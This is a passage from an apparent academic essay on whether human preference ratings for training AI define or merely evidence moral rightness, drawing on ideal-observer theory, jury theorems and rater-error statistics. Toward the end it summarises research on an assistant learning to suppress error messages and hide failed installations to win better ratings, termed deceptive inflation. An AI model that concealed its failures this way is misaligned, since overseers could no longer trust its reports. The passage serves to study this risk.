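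Kawall replies that we can predict an ideal observer's reactions without occupying his standpoint, just as we can predict what a bat will do if we have a good method, without being able to echolocate. He thinks that a person who knows the case well and has a virtuous character can usually predict an ideal observer reliably, and can come closer by gathering facts and looking out for her own biases. Ideal observers would disapprove of torture, for instance, and we can explain why we expect this by pointing to the suffering and to our reactions in similar cases, so we are not "mere moral thermometers".

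A sceptic could suggest that an ideal observer's reactions might depend on facts that no human would think of. For example, his opinion of a white lie might vary with the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall answers that nobody has given a reason to believe this. He also appeals to people of outstanding character, such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless. Nothing suggests that she considered the motion of distant comets when deciding whom to help. If well-informed and virtuous people ignore such facts, we can reasonably expect a virtuous ideal observer to ignore them too.

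Kawall concedes that we won't be able to work out what is right in some cases, because the consequences are unforeseeable or someone involved is an extremely good liar. He doesn't regard this as a special problem for ideal observer theories, since a utilitarian also has trouble working out an action's effects in complicated situations.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could know what is right if Firth's theory were true. It is less useful to a developer, because we can test our predictions about bats by watching bats, but there is no ideal observer to watch. The only checks are other human judgments, so a prejudice that nearly everyone shares could spoil both the predictions and the checks.

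Kawall also relies on a theory of knowledge that suits an individual better than an institution. In his view, a person who judges reliably can know that hiding the defect is wrong without also knowing that she is reliable, because requiring that further knowledge at every step would lead to an infinite regress. That may be true of the rater. The developer, however, is choosing whose verdicts will shape a system that other people use, so he needs some reason to think that these raters are reliable. Without one, he would have chosen reliable raters only by luck.

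Kawall's conditions for reliability also matter. He recommends giving everyone in a dispute the same relevant information, and he endorses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's suggestion that people discuss their moral views, since others can often see a bias that the person who has it cannot. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one person's verdict on most items, with no discussion.

Ben-Moshe is sceptical of some of Kawall's solutions. He thinks Firth made the observer so ideal that the observer lost touch with human sensibilities, which leaves it unclear why the observer's decisions should bind us or move us to act. Kawall's reply is about whether we can know what the observer would approve of, so it does not settle why anyone should care about that approval.

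### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why a theory should use an ideal judge at all. He uses the example of a watch. A watch with a charged battery and a clean mechanism is a better guide to the time, and improving it makes sense because the time doesn't depend on it. But if the watch's reading determined the time, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", as Enoch says in a passage that Sobel quotes. A new battery might change the time, but it could not make the watch more accurate.

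Suppose raters are judging whether a car seller's silence was wrong, and a developer gives them a mechanic's report on the car and ten minutes to think, instead of a short question and one minute. On the evidential reading, this helps because informed and unhurried people are more likely to notice whatever makes the silence wrong. A developer who holds the definitional reading cannot give that reason, because on that reading the verdict of whichever judges the theory selects is what makes the silence wrong. If the theory had selected hurried and ignorant judges, their verdict would have been right.

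Enoch allows that judges under the right conditions might match the truth every time and still only be tracking it, as a perfect watch tracks the time without determining it.

Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists, and anyone else who grounds values in our responses, with a dilemma. A theory based on people's actual responses has a natural motivation, since it ties values closely to real people, but it gives the wrong results in cases like the failed marriage. A theory based on idealised responses gives better results, but Enoch thinks it has no good reason to idealise. In his view, better results are not reason enough, because a great many theories could be made to fit the right answers.

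The philosopher David Lewis had suggested a reason based on how people behave. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more afterwards. Enoch replies that the best explanation of this habit is our belief, perhaps false, that there is an independent value to detect. He exempts theorists who admit that they are revising ordinary ideas about value rather than describing them. A developer could claim this exemption by saying that he is proposing a new use for the word "right". He would then have to persuade the users, and the friend who buys the car, to accept the new use.

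Enoch's argument is most damaging to the view both that the approval of suitable judges makes a reply right and that these judges are suitable because they are more reliable. This view is easy to slip into, but it contradicts itself, because judges can be reliable only if replies are already right or wrong before they judge them.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks there is a better reason for idealising, and that Enoch overlooked it. He imagines a careful test of which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between tastings, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first flavour. They can run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards a favoured result. These precautions ensure that she knows what each flavour tastes like, and they make sense even if no flavour is best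 for her regardless of what she likes.

Informed desires are supposed to work in the same way. The person needs what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, emotional as well as intellectual. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. The woman wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, but no such marriage is available. If desires determine what is good for a person, it is natural to give authority to the desires that respond to the options as they really are.

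Sobel makes this argument about well-being, and he thinks it extends to reasons for action. It can also explain part of Firth's list of traits. A rater who missed the word "defect" and approved of the seller's silence was approving of an ordinary sale, not of hiding a defect. So a definitional theorist can require judges to know the facts without claiming that informed judges are better at detecting wrongness.

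The argument does not explain why judges must be impartial. A rater with an old grudge against the friend might know about the defect, picture the breakdown vividly, and still approve of the seller's silence. She would be approving of the silence as it really is, so Sobel's reason gives no ground for excluding her. This hardly matters in a theory of well-being, since a person may favour herself when the question is what would be good for her. But a theory of right and wrong has to exclude the grudge somehow. Dorsey, who also works on subjectivism, argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have failed to see that it can play very different roles. Informing a judge and removing her grudge do seem to be different roles, and they may need different justifications.

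Sobel also disputes Enoch's claim that the natural starting point is what people actually want. Enoch thinks a person's good should not be alien to her as she is now. But Sobel observes that visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd to refuse to ask for fear that the answer would give them alien desires. People readily treat their better-informed preferences as their own.

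In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejects Sobel's defence and returns to the fact that philosophers who ground values in our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Sobel's position is weakened by his concession that a misinformed person can still be said to desire the option, because he then needs a reason to ignore that desire. His reason is that the desire does not respond to what the option is really like. Applying this test to a marriage requires knowing what the marriage would be like, but not already having a view about whether it would be good. That seems to be the kind of reason Enoch asked for, at least where a person's own good is concerned.

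A perfect forecast may still be impossible. In earlier work, Sobel himself pointed out that someone who has already had many first kisses cannot experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. Raters face a milder version of this problem. A rater who has just read reply B, with its reminder about honesty, cannot read reply A as the seller would if it were the only reply on his screen.

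### Colour and praise

Jurjako (2017), in *Normative Reasons*, answers Enoch by comparing reasons with colours. If a red car looks brown under a street lamp, a passer-by who calls it brown is mistaken. This is true even on the view of colour that Harman described, which ties redness to people's visual reactions, because the passer-by's experience counts for less in poor light. Jurjako argues that a theory of reasons can similarly restrict whose responses count and when.

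Enoch argued that ordinary talk about value assumes facts that are independent of us. Jurjako thinks that talk about reasons assumes only that people can be wrong about them, which an idealised theory already allows. He still holds such a theory in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026). On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when she is rational.

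The colour analogy shows that we can coherently correct people's responses even if those responses define the right answer. It is much less help in choosing the conditions under which responses should count. For colour, we can mostly rely on usual conditions, such as daylight and ordinary eyesight, so a developer could find out whether a car is red by asking ten people to look at it at noon. But the usual conditions for moral judgment include self-interest and the prejudices of the day, and a slaveholding society would have had normal judges too. Moral theorists therefore want judges who are better than normal, and the colour analogy doesn't show what would make them better.

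Jurjako also says he does not assume that rational people with different beliefs and desires will reach the same judgments. This may be right about reasons, but it would be awkward for a developer who fits one reward model to everybody's ratings, because if two fully rational people can have different reasons, there may be no single target to fit the model to.

Ben-Moshe's answer to Enoch covers bias. He describes a child who is pleased when his mother praises a drawing that his brother drew. In time the praise stops satisfying him, because she has the facts wrong. Later, even praise for his own drawing may not satisfy him, because his mother has a personal stake. He then looks for someone who doesn't. Ben-Moshe thinks people arrive at Smith's impartial spectator by the same kind of correction. Because their assessments of one another consisted of approval and disapproval from the start,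 he infers that the spectator's approval makes conduct appropriate and is not just evidence that it is.

A critic will resist that inference. Enoch could say that the child is looking for a better detector of good drawings, which fits the child's behaviour as well as Ben-Moshe's description does. Ben-Moshe claims that his theory can meet two requirements of our practices. The standard must not depend on what any actual person or group happens to approve of, and it must be possible that all of us have been wrong.

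If Ben-Moshe meets those demands, real raters do not define the right answer, since the whole panel might be wrong. The same follows from any successful reply to Enoch, because a theory that can justify its ideal judge still distinguishes that judge from real raters. If all the replies fail, the definitional reading has only actual responses to define the right answer, so raters can never be mistaken. The outcome of this dispute therefore makes little difference to a developer, because either way raters cannot both define the right answer and make errors about it.

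### Does best opinion determine the truth or reflect it?

Around 1990 the philosopher Crispin Wright put the question in a general form. On some subjects, the opinions people form under the best conditions seem bound to be true, and Wright asked whether these opinions determine the truth or only reflect it. The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

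Wright proposed tests for whether best opinion determines the truth or is only evidence of it. Roughly, it determines the truth only if we can know without investigation that opinions formed under certain conditions will be true. We must be able to specify those conditions, since "whatever conditions ensure that people get it right" would make the claim trivial. We must also be able to tell that someone meets them without first settling the question she is judging, and there must be no better explanation of why her opinion matches the truth than that it determines the truth.

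People's judgements in good conditions could plausibly define a car's colour, because we can say what good light and normal eyesight are without knowing whether the car is red. They don't define its length, because a tape measure can show that everyone who looked was wrong, however good the light.

It is harder to tell which reading fits moral questions. Firth and Rawls both described a good judge without mentioning the judge's verdicts, as Wright's tests require. But some of the traits are difficult to check without taking a moral position. Suppose one judge gives extra weight to a buyer's interests because the buyer is the seller's friend. The judges' disagreement is partly about whether she is biased or has noticed that friends owe each other more than strangers do. If so, we can't always identify the good judges first and then use their verdicts to determine the right answer.

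Both of Wright's alternatives concern the best opinion available, which a rating seldom is. A rater could usually judge better with more time and information, such as a mechanic's report. If the best opinion determines what is right, her quick verdict is evidence of what that opinion would be. If the best opinion reflects what is right, her verdict is also evidence of what is right, but weaker evidence than the best opinion.

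### Verdicts that do settle the matter

Some actual verdicts are authoritative without appeal to an ideal judge. If a person reads two poems about a goldfish and prefers the first, a panel of critics cannot show that she doesn't. In *Pain for objectivists*, Sobel (2005) examines attempts to explain our reasons in matters of mere taste without appealing to desires, and concludes that there is not yet a plausible rival to explaining them by what people want. His later paper helps explain why such verdicts are authoritative. In matters of taste, people often have unusually good access to what they are judging. Someone who has just read both poems has nearly all the information that an idealised version of her would have.

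A rater's verdict on a poem settles only whether she likes it. If she is a contractor, it is evidence about whether the customers will like the poem, but her taste may differ from theirs. If she is the customer, her liking it is a good reason to give her similar poems. Even then, she may like a reply that does not benefit her, just as a person may want a marriage that does not benefit them.

Other verdicts settle a matter because the person giving them has the authority to decide it. When a magazine editor chooses the first poem, that is the one the magazine will print, even if she chose badly. In the car sale, the friend has this kind of authority over his own claims. If he says, "I'll take the car as it is, and I don't want to hear about any faults," he has probably released the seller from the duty to tell him. Seven raters could not release the seller by guessing that the friend would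 say this.

Developers also have some authority over their products. A company can decide that its chatbot will write short replies and avoid slang, and that decision doesn't need to match any fact about the ideal length of a reply. Raters who then mark the shorter reply as better are applying the company's decision, and they can apply it wrongly, so their votes are evidence of what the instructions require. The same was true of the contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues, whose instructions changed between training and evaluation. The authority lay with the people who wrote the instructions, and it covered only what they had a right to decide. A company has no right to decide on the friend's behalf that he has no claim to know about the defect.

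Liking and authority can therefore each justify treating ratings as defining the right answer. A developer who relies on either should be able to name the person whose liking or decision counts, and show that it can settle the question being rated.

### Fair process as a licence

People who disagree about morality may still need to share an AI system. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task in choosing values for AI is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and fair ways of choosing those principles, rather than to identify the true moral theory. People hold different and reasonable moral beliefs, and he thinks imposing one group's beliefs on everyone else would be a kind of domination. He considers several approaches, including an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons, and methods from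 social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual views into a collective decision.

On this approach, a choice of values is legitimate because of the way people made it, just as the winner of a fair election is entitled to govern even if the voters picked the worse candidate. The approach differs from the definitional reading, under which the judges' approval would make the chosen values right. It also differs from the evidential reading, because the result can bind people who have no reason to think it correct.

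Ordinary ratings do not obviously have the authority to define the right answer. The contractors who compared replies for Ouyang and colleagues were following instructions as part of a job, and nobody had appointed them to make rules for the people the system would affect. If seven of ten raters chose A because it was pleasant to read, it would be strange to treat their votes as a public decision that sellers may hide defects, especially since the friend who buys the car had no say. A fair process would at least have to tell participants what they were deciding and give a say to the people the rule would disadvantage. Ratings could be part of such a process if someone designed it that way.

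A deeper objection is that fairness cannot replace all of morality. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, discuss Enoch's argument that moral disputes are more like disputes about facts than clashes of preference. Two friends who want to see different films could fairly toss a coin, and it would be stubborn to insist. But a coin toss seems the wrong way to settle a disagreement about whether one of them may cheat a buyer. Enoch takes this as a sign that moral disputes concern a truth. Anyone who agrees with him will see a fair process as a way to decide what a shared system will do while people still disagree about what is right.

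That may be all Gabriel needs, since a shared system has to do something in the meantime. But which process is fair is itself a moral question, and a majority vote on whether majority voting is fair would not answer it. Someone has to judge whether the process gave the friend a proper hearing, and that person may be mistaken. Considered judgments about fairness then serve as evidence again.

Fair process and personal authority justify decisions, and a person's liking something justifies claims about her own taste. But a developer who wants ratings to show which reply is right has to choose whether they define the right answer or only give evidence of it, and that choice affects what he can count as a mistake. The table below has two rows for the definitional reading because that reading changes so much when real raters replace the ideal observer.

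| Reading | Target | Rater error | Cure for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional, with an ideal observer as judge | What any ideal observer would approve of | Approving of something that an ideal observer would not | Better information and less bias, so that raters predict the observer more reliably |
| Definitional, with the raters themselves as judges | What these raters prefer | None, except a click that fails to record the rater's preference | More accurate recording |
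| Evidential | The right answer, or the principles that support it | A verdict that departs from the right answer or from sound principles | Better conditions for judging, comparison with other evidence, and principles that can overrule a verdict |

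## Statistical theory of learning from judges who make mistakes

On the evidential reading, seven votes for reply A are some reason to think that the man may hide the defect. The strength of that reason depends on how raters make mistakes. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls expected that "individual predilections will tend to be canceled out" once the principles cover many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. Mathematicians have studied this kind of cancelling since the eighteenth century, and their results show how much of it to expect.

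### How a majority improves on one judge

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first jury theorem, a result about how a group's accuracy depends on its size. He considered a choice between two answers, one of them correct, and assumed that every judge has the same chance, above one half, of being right. He also assumed that the judges' errors are independent, so that learning that one judge was wrong gives no clue to whether another was. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

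Suppose that three judges are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. A majority of eleven such judges is right 92% of the time, because the majority is wrong only when at least six judges are wrong, and that many independent errors are unlikely.

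When judges do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%. Adding weak judges to a strong one can also lower accuracy. If a developer has one rater who is right 90% of the time and adds two who are right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, because the two weak raters can outvote the strong one.

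Condorcet's theorem also needs a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the size of the group, its discussions and the way it counts votes must not affect which answer is correct. A developer who lets the raters define the right answer therefore can't use the theorem, but one who defines it by an ideal observer's reaction can, since that reaction doesn't depend on the raters.

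### Errors that judges make together

Raters who never meet and vote in secret can still make the same mistakes, because the same things may influence them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence (such as a witness every juror hears), shared concepts and methods, and distractions such as noise or heat. The ten raters in the car sale read the same two replies under the same instructions.

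Suppose every judge is wrong on the same 10% of cases. On the other 90%, their errors are independent and each judge is right about 78% of the time. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%, as before, but the majority vote of a large group is much less accurate than it would be if all the errors were independent.

| Number of judges | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, all judges wrong together on 10% of cases |
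|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 88% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |

No number of judges can do better than 90%. With three judges the columns are almost the same, so a developer who tested raters singly or in small panels would have little warning of this limit.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more general theorem of this kind in 2013. They assumed only that judges are more often in easy situations, where they tend to be right, than in equally misleading ones. The majority's accuracy still rises with the size of the group, but only towards the probability that the situation is easy, plus half the probability that it pushes judges neither way. The evidence and circumstances that the judges share therefore limit how accurate the majority can be.

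Dietrich points out a tension between two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, that judges err independently and that each is right more than half the time. Once we hold the judges' shared influences fixed, their remaining errors may well be independent. But in some cases the shared influence misleads, and there the judges are no longer right more than half the time. Holding more shared causes fixed therefore makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that judges are always better than chance.

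Discussion, which Kawall recommended, usually improves judgment, but it also makes people's errors more alike by giving them the same information and arguments. Suppose that three judges who discuss a case always end up agreeing, and that this raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%. They do slightly better than three judges who decide independently, whose majority is right 78% of the time, but worse than eleven independent judges, whose majority is right 92% of the time.

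Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective number of raters. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, then n raters carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten raters count for about 3.6, and no number of raters counts for more than five. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this idea to reward modelling, suggesting that the conditions under which raters work may make their answers correlated and so shrink the effective sample.

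Rawls's claim still holds if we read it literally, since it was about individual predilections. His conditions on considered judgments remove some causes of shared error, such as fear and self-interest, before any averaging. He also asked for a wide variety of cases, which can reveal shared errors that adding raters would not reveal. If a warm tone sways every rater, and the warm reply favours silence in one case and honesty in another, anyone trying to fit principles to both verdicts will struggle and may notice the role of tone.

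A bias that is the same in every case would cause no such trouble. If raters always gave too little weight to people absent from the conversation, like the friend, their verdicts would still be consistent with one another and with a neat set of principles. Rawls thought it unreasonable to trust a judgment when competent people disagree about it, but their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

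### The car sale by Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, the seven votes should multiply the odds that A is right by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a vote if A is right divided by its probability if B is right.

Suppose each of the ten raters has a 70% chance of choosing the right reply, independently of the others. If A is right, seven raters judged correctly and three erred, which has probability proportional to 0.7⁷ × 0.3³. If B is right, only three judged correctly, which has probability proportional to 0.3⁷ × 0.7³. The ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1 in favour of A. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 97% confident in A. Someone who began at 10 to 1 in favour of B should now favour A by about 3 to 1.

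Only the margin of four votes matters in this calculation, so a vote of 504 to 500 would also give odds of 30 to 1. But a thousand raters with 70% accuracy would almost never split so evenly. Such a vote would be a reason to doubt the 70% figure, and therefore the odds calculated from it.

Now suppose that the raters respond only to the tone of the replies, and that the warmer reply is the right one in 70% of questions. The seven votes for A then show that A is warmer. This is evidence that A is right, but only at odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, the same as a single verdict from a judge who is 70% accurate. Seven hundred votes out of a thousand would be no stronger evidence, because they would just confirm that A is warmer, which anyone can see by reading the replies.

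If warm replies are right only as often as cool ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the vote gives no evidence either way. The vote could even be evidence against A. People who ask a chatbot for permission may often be asking about something they shouldn't do, and the warm reply then grants it. If the warmer reply were wrong on 70% of such questions, the vote would favour B by 2.3 to 1.

The same ten votes can therefore support A strongly, weakly or not at all, or support B, but the reward model's score gap would be 0.85 in every case. The gap depends on the share of raters who chose A, not on how many raters there were. It would be the same if seventy out of a hundred raters chose A, although that result would make it practically certain that A was right if the raters were independent. A developer who reads the gap as a measure of how much better A is makes an assumption that doesn't follow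 from treating ratings as evidence. If raters are 70% accurate on every question, every pair of replies will end up with a gap of about 0.85, whether the difference between the replies is slight or serious.

### Random flips and shared leanings

Many models of rater error assume random flips, where the recorded choice has probability e of being the opposite of the one the rater would have made with proper attention. If a proportion p of attentive raters would choose A, the recorded proportion is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

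Random flips leave the majority on the same side when the flip rate e is below one half. A true preference of 70% becomes 66% with a flip rate of 10%, and 54% with a flip rate of 40%. At a flip rate of 50% the votes carry no information, and above that the majority reverses. Anyone who knows e can recover the true proportion by subtracting e from the recorded proportion and dividing by 1 − 2e. Christiano and colleagues made a correction of this sort by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of the random answers are correct by chance.

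Flips at rate e still multiply the majority's margin by 1 − 2e, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many votes, or 25 times as many when e is 40%. They also distort the distances between scores. With 10% flips, a 99% majority is recorded as 89%, and the score gap falls by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.1. A 60% majority is recorded as 58%, and its gap shrinks by only about a fifth. A system that has to trade one quality against another could therefore make the wrong trade-offs even though every majority is on the correct side.

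A bias that raters share is worse than random mistakes. Suppose that raters would prefer B if they ignored tone, with a score gap of 0.5, so that about 62% would choose it, but that A's warmth adds 1.35 to its score for every rater. A then leads by 0.85, and about 70% of raters choose it. More votes make the estimate of 0.85 more precise, but they do not separate the 1.35 for warmth from the 0.5 for substance. Random flips at any rate below one half could not have turned a majority for B into a majority for A.

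In this example, the raters' votes can be entirely independent of one another given the two replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the same point about working conditions, which can bias the learned reward if they systematically shift people's preferences, even when the ratings are independent. When errors are correlated, extra raters help only up to a limit, and they do nothing to correct a shift. The reward model may then learn to favour warmth in any reply, and training would add it everywhere.

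Developers can sometimes turn a bias that raters share into random noise. If raters tend to choose whichever reply appears on the left, showing each reply on the left half the time makes the bias favour A and B equally. This works because a reply's position is unrelated to its content. Tone is harder to separate from substance, though a developer could have someone rewrite both replies in the same tone and collect the votes again.

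In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it did not look much like random flipping. Removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas purely random errors would have averaged out more evenly.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

So far the raters' accuracy has been an assumption. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating it from the raters' answers alone. They had in mind medical records, in which several clinicians may record different answers for one patient and nobody knows the correct one.

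Their method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority answer for each question. It treats these guesses as correct to estimate how often each observer errs, then uses the error rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It repeats these steps until the estimates of the answers and error rates stop changing. An observer's error rate can depend on the true answer, so an observer might be good at recognising honest advice but poor at spotting dishonest advice.

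A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that three raters judge many pairs of replies, and that each is wrong equally often whichever reply is right. Let a rater's edge be twice her accuracy minus one, so that a rater who is right 90% of the time has an edge of 0.8 and one who guesses has an edge of zero. If two raters' errors are independent, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their edges.

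If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%, the products of their edges are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that include Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of her edge, 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her edge is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 60% for Cara, without anyone knowing which replies were right.

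The calculation relied on strong assumptions. Each pair must have one right answer, and each rater's error rates must stay the same from pair to pair. Several raters must judge the same pairs, which rules out most of the data of Ouyang and colleagues, who collected one verdict per comparison. The raters must also be better than chance overall. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same rates of agreement as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, because edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 have the same pairwise products as edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Only the assumption that people are mostly right excludes the lower accuracies.

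The most important assumption is that raters make errors independently. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara are each right 70% of the time, but Ann and Ben are both swayed by a warm tone and agree on 90% of pairs. Each agrees with Cara on only 58%. The calculation now gives Ann and Ben an accuracy of about 95% and Cara about 59%, so it overestimates the two raters who share a bias and underestimates the third.

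*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a related method for reward models, which learns a trust weight for each expert from the preferences alone. An expert who answers at random ends up with a weight near zero. One who consistently opposes the learned reward gets a negative weight, so the method counts that expert's vote for B as a vote for A. A theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the data determine the rewards and the weights except for a change of scale and zero point, but not which end of the reward scale is better. In practice the method chooses by starting from a reward of zero and following the majority, which the paper describes as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". If most experts consistently preferred wrong advice, the method would reverse the votes of the few who preferred right advice.

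The assumption that every pair has one right answer may also fail. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that sometimes neither option is better and the two aren't equal either, as perhaps with careers in law and music. Preference data can't reveal a person's values in such cases, because she has no preference between the options. A button for marking these cases would help only if raters could reliably tell them apart from cases where they are unsure or indifferent.

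### Values and errors in the same behaviour

The mirror-image solution for Ann, Ben and Cara is an example of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work out what a person values by watching everything she does. They explained her behaviour with a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which represents how she turns values into actions, including her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

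They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Suppose that a rater always chooses the warmer of two replies. At least four explanations fit every choice she will ever make:

- She values warmth and chooses well.
- She values honest advice, but warmth misleads her.
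- She values nothing in particular and clicks out of habit.
- She hates warmth and always chooses the reply she likes least.

More data would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also used an earlier result to show that acting on a guess could turn out badly, because whatever the observer does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

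Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The explanation that the rater values nothing and clicks out of habit is among the simplest, because it contains little beyond a description of what she does. The explanation that she hates whatever she chooses is almost exactly as simple as its opposite, because it only takes two minus signs, one on her values and one on her planner. A realistic account of a person would be much longer, because it would have to include the size of every bias. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifts with irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine.

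This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the paper has to assume a reasonable one. It also conjectures that the true account of a person is complicated, and supports this with examples rather than proof because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account.

People nevertheless judge one another's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what someone is likely to value and what counts as behaving sensibly. These assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone. Asking the person isn't enough either, because people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

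A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry formula to ratings already assumes something of this kind, namely that raters choose in proportion to the quality of replies, apart from random noise. Under that assumption the developer can recover the scores, but the votes don't support the assumption itself. Rawls's conditions on judges and judgments also contain normative assumptions, such as that fear and self-interest distort a verdict, and he did not derive these assumptions from the verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium among the philosophical proposals for separating values from mistakes, and call them all "underdefined and disputed". Their theorem shows that something of the sort is unavoidable, but not that such proposals are wrong.

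Votes can therefore still be evidence of what is right, but only given a view about how voters make mistakes. In the same way, a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature only given a view about how thermometers work.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters make some errors because they see only part of an AI system's work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Earlier theory had shown that if raters see everything and choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best behaviour.

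In their main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

Suppose that a rater values not trying at 0, a failure with a visible error at −3, and a hidden failure at −5. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a log with no error conceals a failure, she will value it at −1 on average and prefer it to a log with an error message. Training on ratings like hers teaches the assistant to hide its failures, although she would rank a hidden failure last if she could see it. She would prefer the visible error only if she thought the chance of concealment was above 60%.

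A rater who is too suspicious causes a different fault. In another example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the rater takes this to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends his weekly meeting proving that he has worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

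They call the two faults deceptive inflation and overjustification. A system shows deceptive inflation if it makes raters overestimate its work more than a reference system does, and so gets better ratings. It shows overjustification if it makes raters underestimate its work less than the reference system does, but its work is worse. They proved that when what happens fully determines what raters see, a system that gets the best ratings without being the best must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best system that is rated lower.

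A developer might try to correct for the raters' limited view by modelling what they believe when they see a given log. Lang and colleagues showed that this helps, but not always enough. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The rater's comparisons can determine only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely and the average is 6, the values could be 6 and 6, or 106 for hiding messages and −94 for leaving them on. Both pairs fit every rating she could give, and a system that adopted the second would hide error messages whenever it could.

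The team tested the correction on four small simulated problems where ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour. With the correction, the system found the best behaviour in three, but the team attributed one of those successes to luck because the ratings had left the values ambiguous there, as they had in the problem where it failed. They also proved that where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. This is encouraging, but a developer would still need to know roughly what each rater believes, and beliefs differ from person to person.

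Raters can also share an error because they all have the same limited information. The ten raters in the car sale see only the seller's message. If he wrote "a small fault" and the fault is in the brakes, all ten will judge the wrong case, and asking a thousand more people to read the same message won't reveal the mistake.

### What raters believe about the system

A rater may see everything that happened and still misjudge what the system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*). A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the clip of the cliff road. If the car drives imperfectly, training on her preference teaches it to take a road it will sometimes fall off.

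In their model, the chance that a rater prefers a clip depends on how good its actions would be if the system afterwards behaved as she imagines. They conclude that she should imagine, roughly, a system with the abilities this one can actually reach through training on her ratings, rather than a perfect system. If her estimate of an action's value differs by δ from the estimate she would make with ideal beliefs, the trained system's expected performance falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. The fall is at most 10δ when γ is 0.9 and at most 100δ when γ is 0.99, so mistaken beliefs can reduce performance more when distant consequences carry more weight. The proof covers a simple setting with noiseless ratings of single steps, where training at one point does not affect behaviour elsewhere.

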